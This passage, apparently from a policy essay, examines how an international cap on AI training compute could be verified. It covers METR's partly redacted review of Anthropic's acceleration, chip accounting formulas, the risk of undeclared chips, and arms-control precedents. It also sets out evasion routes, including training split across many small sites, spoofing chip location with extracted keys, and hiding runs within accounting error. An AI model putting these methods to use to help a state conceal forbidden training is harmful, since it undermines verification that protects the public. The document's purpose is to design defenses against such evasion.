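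*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR on the data METR received, which included figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute for each, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

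The withheld models' scores affected this conclusion because they make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise progressed at its old pace. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue this. Including the withheld models raises the estimated growth of AECI from about 1.7 times the earlier rate, the figure in an Anthropic system card, to about 1.9 times.

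Access to compute figures made an even larger difference. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Testing models could not have established this, because a score measures at most the product A × C. METR had figures for C, so it could conclude that the additional progress came from A.

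Anthropic did not let METR publish the numbers behind this. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A foreign verifier trying to set A_max would have most wanted the estimates of algorithmic progress.

The public evidence leaves the size of the speedup uncertain. METR's estimates of growth ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it analyzed the AECI scores, and at 1.1 Anthropic would hardly have sped up. METR had other reasons for choosing a figure near 2, but readers cannot check most of the best ones. Publishing everything might not have resolved the uncertainty, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

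METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. According to Brinsa, the company's public report in August said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and judged that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which the public report alone gave readers little reason to suspect.

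METR's access had limits that would matter more to a treaty verifier. Brinsa writes that METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models. If so, it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Bot Mutiny adds that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities. METR was not looking for undeclared models, so its assessment gives little evidence of whether inspectors would find one.

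### Why a rival state would get less

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the evidence could help other AI developers. That concern would be stronger with a rival state's inspectors, who report to a government with developers of its own. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information, the facts a compute cap depends on, as examples of what Anthropic considers commercially sensitive.

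Anthropic has been reluctant to share the same material even with a friendly country's legislature. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the unredacted METR report, and the company did not provide it. Byrne (2026) asked again in a letter of December 4, this time for a confidential copy by December 11.

Inspectors from a rival state would also have to assume that the hosts might deceive them, since the hosts could choose which buildings, servers and staff they saw. METR's conclusions rest partly on its own judgment. People who trust METR may accept that judgment, but a government deciding whether to stop its own training runs would want evidence it could check.

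Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a related problem with plans to have outsiders "verify" or "audit" AI safety, which is that companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute. Compliance with a compute cap is easier to state as a definite claim, such as "No training run used more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP", and an inspector may be able to check it without learning how the state's best models work.

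### Accounting for every chip

Chips can perform only so many operations in a given time. If inspectors know how many chips a state has, they know the most it could have computed, and they can subtract whatever they have verified:

largest possible hidden run = N × v × t − U

Here N is the number of chips, v is the number of operations each can perform per second, t is the time in seconds, and U is the number of operations that went into verified uses. The procedure has four steps:

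1. The operator logs all chip use, including who started each job, which chips it ran on, for how long, and with what code or model.
2. The auditor converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and checks that the logs and idle time add up to the hours available.
3. The auditor verifies a sample of the jobs, for instance by repeating part of the work, and subtracts the uses that pass.
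4. The auditor asks whether the remaining compute could hold a forbidden run.

If the remainder is smaller than the limit, the known chips cannot have carried out a forbidden run in that period. If it is larger, the state may still be innocent, because the remainder includes computing that was poorly recorded or used for jobs nobody has checked.

Dean and Larsen describe a detailed version for AI companies in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). It is meant to verify a slowdown in which companies move compute away from improving their models. In one example, the share of compute going to capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. The company publishes its allocation every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks it.

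The company also describes perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, picked at random in proportion to their compute. A fake project that uses 10% of the non-capabilities compute has a 96% chance of being picked. One that uses 2% has only a 45% chance, but over six disclosures, or twelve weeks, the chance rises to 97%. The auditor still has to recognize the project as fake when it appears.

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure could withstand companies with strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under such pressure, but the system is only a proposal and would need an auditor with access to the records. They worry most about companies using compute outside their accounts and labeling capabilities research as something else.

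Whether a 6% error is small enough depends on how many chips a state has. Suppose the error is a share of all the compute in the logs, and a violator can put all the compute hidden within that error into one run. The table is based on an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each H100 and the earlier limit of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| H100s in the accounts | Total compute in 90 days (FLOP) | 6% of the total (FLOP) | Compared with the limit |
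|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | Less than a fifth of it |
| 250,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | Just below it |
| 1,500,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | More than five times as much |

The last row uses the capacity of a single site, Colossus 2. To rule out a forbidden run in 90 days, a verifier of a state with that many chips would need an error of about 1%. Ruling out a longer run would require a smaller error. With 250,000 chips, for example, the unexplained 6% would exceed the limit after 97 days.

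When setting a minimum, the verifier can safely use an ordinary chip speed for v, but a maximum requires the highest speed the state could achieve. An H100's theoretical peak in 16-bit calculations is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, two and a half times the figure in the table. At that speed, the unexplained compute of 250,000 chips would be more than twice the limit.

Physical restrictions can help where the accounts are too coarse. Large training runs need fast connections between chips, and *Summary* mentions limiting those connections as one way to prevent such runs. If a data center built to serve customers cannot train a large model efficiently, a few percent of unexplained use there is much less alarming.

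Unlike a test score, the formula does not depend on K or A. A secret algorithmic advance can make a model stronger, but it does not let a chip perform more operations, and withholding a model does not change the number of chips. A verifier can therefore calculate the maximum number of operations that the chips it knows about could perform, which it could not learn from any collection of models.

### The chips that nobody declares

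The formula fails if N is too small. At the same speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, about 16,000 undeclared H100s could reach the limit in 90 days, and about 4,000 could do it in a year. Scher and Thiergart give an example of a cluster of 5,000 H100s that would not stand out on a national grid. That cluster would need less than ten months.

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a verifier can look for missing chips by comparing production and sales records with the chips that inspectors have counted. But if a state acquired a million H100s before the agreement and the records are accurate to within 2%, as many as 20,000 could go undetected. Those chips could carry out a run at the limit in 72 days. Records are also likely to be worst for smuggled chips, and a state might be able to make some chips itself.

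A chip's replies to signals could help show where it is. If several servers send the chip a signal and time the reply, the delays show roughly how far away it can be. *Summary* points out that a capable attacker could extract the secret key that identifies a chip, then send replies from somewhere else. In-person inspections avoid this problem, but inspectors have to know which buildings to visit.

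A state could also spread its chips over many small sites. Rahman tested this against an agreement that Scher and others proposed in 2025, which would require states to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. In Rahman's simulation, the sites communicate over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the copies are averaged, which greatly reduces the data they exchange.

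Spreading training across many small sites makes it less efficient, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges and the sites do not have enough memory for a model of the ideal size. In one simulated configuration, 101 sites with $91 million of hardware do the equivalent of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data center. Rahman puts the efficiency at 0.258, so the chips actually perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the limit of 5 × 10²⁵. Because the model is also far too small for the amount of training, it is only as good as one that a single data center could train with 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

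A state could therefore technically break the cap quite cheaply, but its model would be much weaker than one normally trained with that many operations. Reaching the frontier this way is expensive. In the simulation, the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware, and the model is only as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Distributed training is an active field of research, so an evader could eventually do better than these figures.

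Rahman recommends registering clusters by their memory as well as their computing power. Fifty older A100 chips have no more computing power than the 16 H100s the limit allows, but they have about three times as much memory, which makes them attractive to an evader. A limit on memory would force the evader to use more and smaller sites, each of which might be discovered.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

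The people who install chips, pay for electricity or train models may know about an undeclared site long before an inspector does. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. An international agreement would need a channel outside the state and protection for witnesses' families, because a state can make domestic protections worthless by punishing its own witnesses.

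Inspectors could also interview staff under prearranged rules, which *Summary* mentions as an addition to whistleblower programs. Inspectors should choose whom to interview and question each person separately, since a cover story is harder to keep consistent across many accounts. Witnesses can point inspectors to missing chips, but if nobody reports any, that is weak evidence that none are missing.

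### Two rules from arms control

American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem with missiles. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited the number of launchers for missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads. Once a side had flight-tested a type of missile with such warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, even if some carried only one. A similar rule covered the launchers. The treaty never entered into force, but its counting rule shows how an agreement can avoid depending on a fact that the other side cannot observe.

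The closest equivalent for AI models would be to rate every version of a model at the best performance seen from any version. Fable would count as Mythos, so its safeguards would not make the state look weaker. But outsiders cannot recognize a "type" of model as they could a type of missile. Two products may share the same weights without outsiders knowing, and a withheld model has no known type.

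The rule fits data centers better because, like silos, large ones are visible from above. A verifier could presume that every site capable of a forbidden training run has carried one out. But SALT II allowed each side more than a thousand launchers for such missiles, so an honest side that was overcounted lost part of its allowance without breaking the treaty. A cap on single training runs has no such allowance, so the same presumption would put every state with a large data center in violation. An agreement could avoid this by letting states rebut the presumption with good accounts, or by limiting the number of large sites instead.

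START I, signed in 1991, dealt with another form of concealment. During a test flight, a missile transmits telemetry, which includes measurements such as its acceleration, and the other side can learn about the missile by intercepting these signals. SALT II had banned encrypting them only where encryption impeded verification, and the two governments disagreed about when it did. Under START I, each side had to broadcast all the measurements and could not encrypt or jam them, with limited exceptions. It also had to give the other side recordings and the information needed to interpret them.

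An AI agreement could similarly prohibit operators from hiding certain measurements of a large training run, such as power use, network traffic and the number of chips in use. It would probably be better to list these measurements in advance, because a general ban on "impeding verification" would risk repeating the dispute that SALT II caused.

Unlike with a missile launch, people outside a data center can't be sure of detecting the start of a training run. Radar and satellites could detect a launch, so when the missile's signal was encrypted, the other side at least knew it was missing something. If a state hides a whole training run, its rivals have no encrypted signal to alert them. Another difference is that a competitor can use detailed training records to learn how to build a better model, as Anthropic argued about the evidence it redacted. Power readings reveal less, but a verifier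 also learns less from them about what the chips are doing.

### When a model should trigger an inspection

A verifier should ask for an explanation whenever a state shows a model that seems too strong for its declared compute, even without proof of a breach. In the earlier example of a model that scored 60%, only the central estimate was above the limit. That would justify requesting the training records and looking more closely at the state's chips, but not accusing the state of a breach.

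Inspectors could then repeat parts of the declared run. If the records prove accurate, the developer has found more efficient methods, and the verifier should raise A_max for its other estimates. If not, inspectors can look for missing hours in the chip accounts, undeclared sites, or signs that the developer took the capability from another model. The agreement should treat these requests as routine so that honest developers do not hide their best work.

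A state should not get fewer inspections because its visible models are weak. If it did, violators would have another reason to show weak models, and honest states that found inspections a nuisance might do the same. A verifier would do better to choose some sites at random and the rest according to how many chips a state has and how much of their use remains unexplained. Two states that each have 250,000 chips and account for their use equally well should get the same scrutiny, even if one has a famous model and the other has released nothing of interest.
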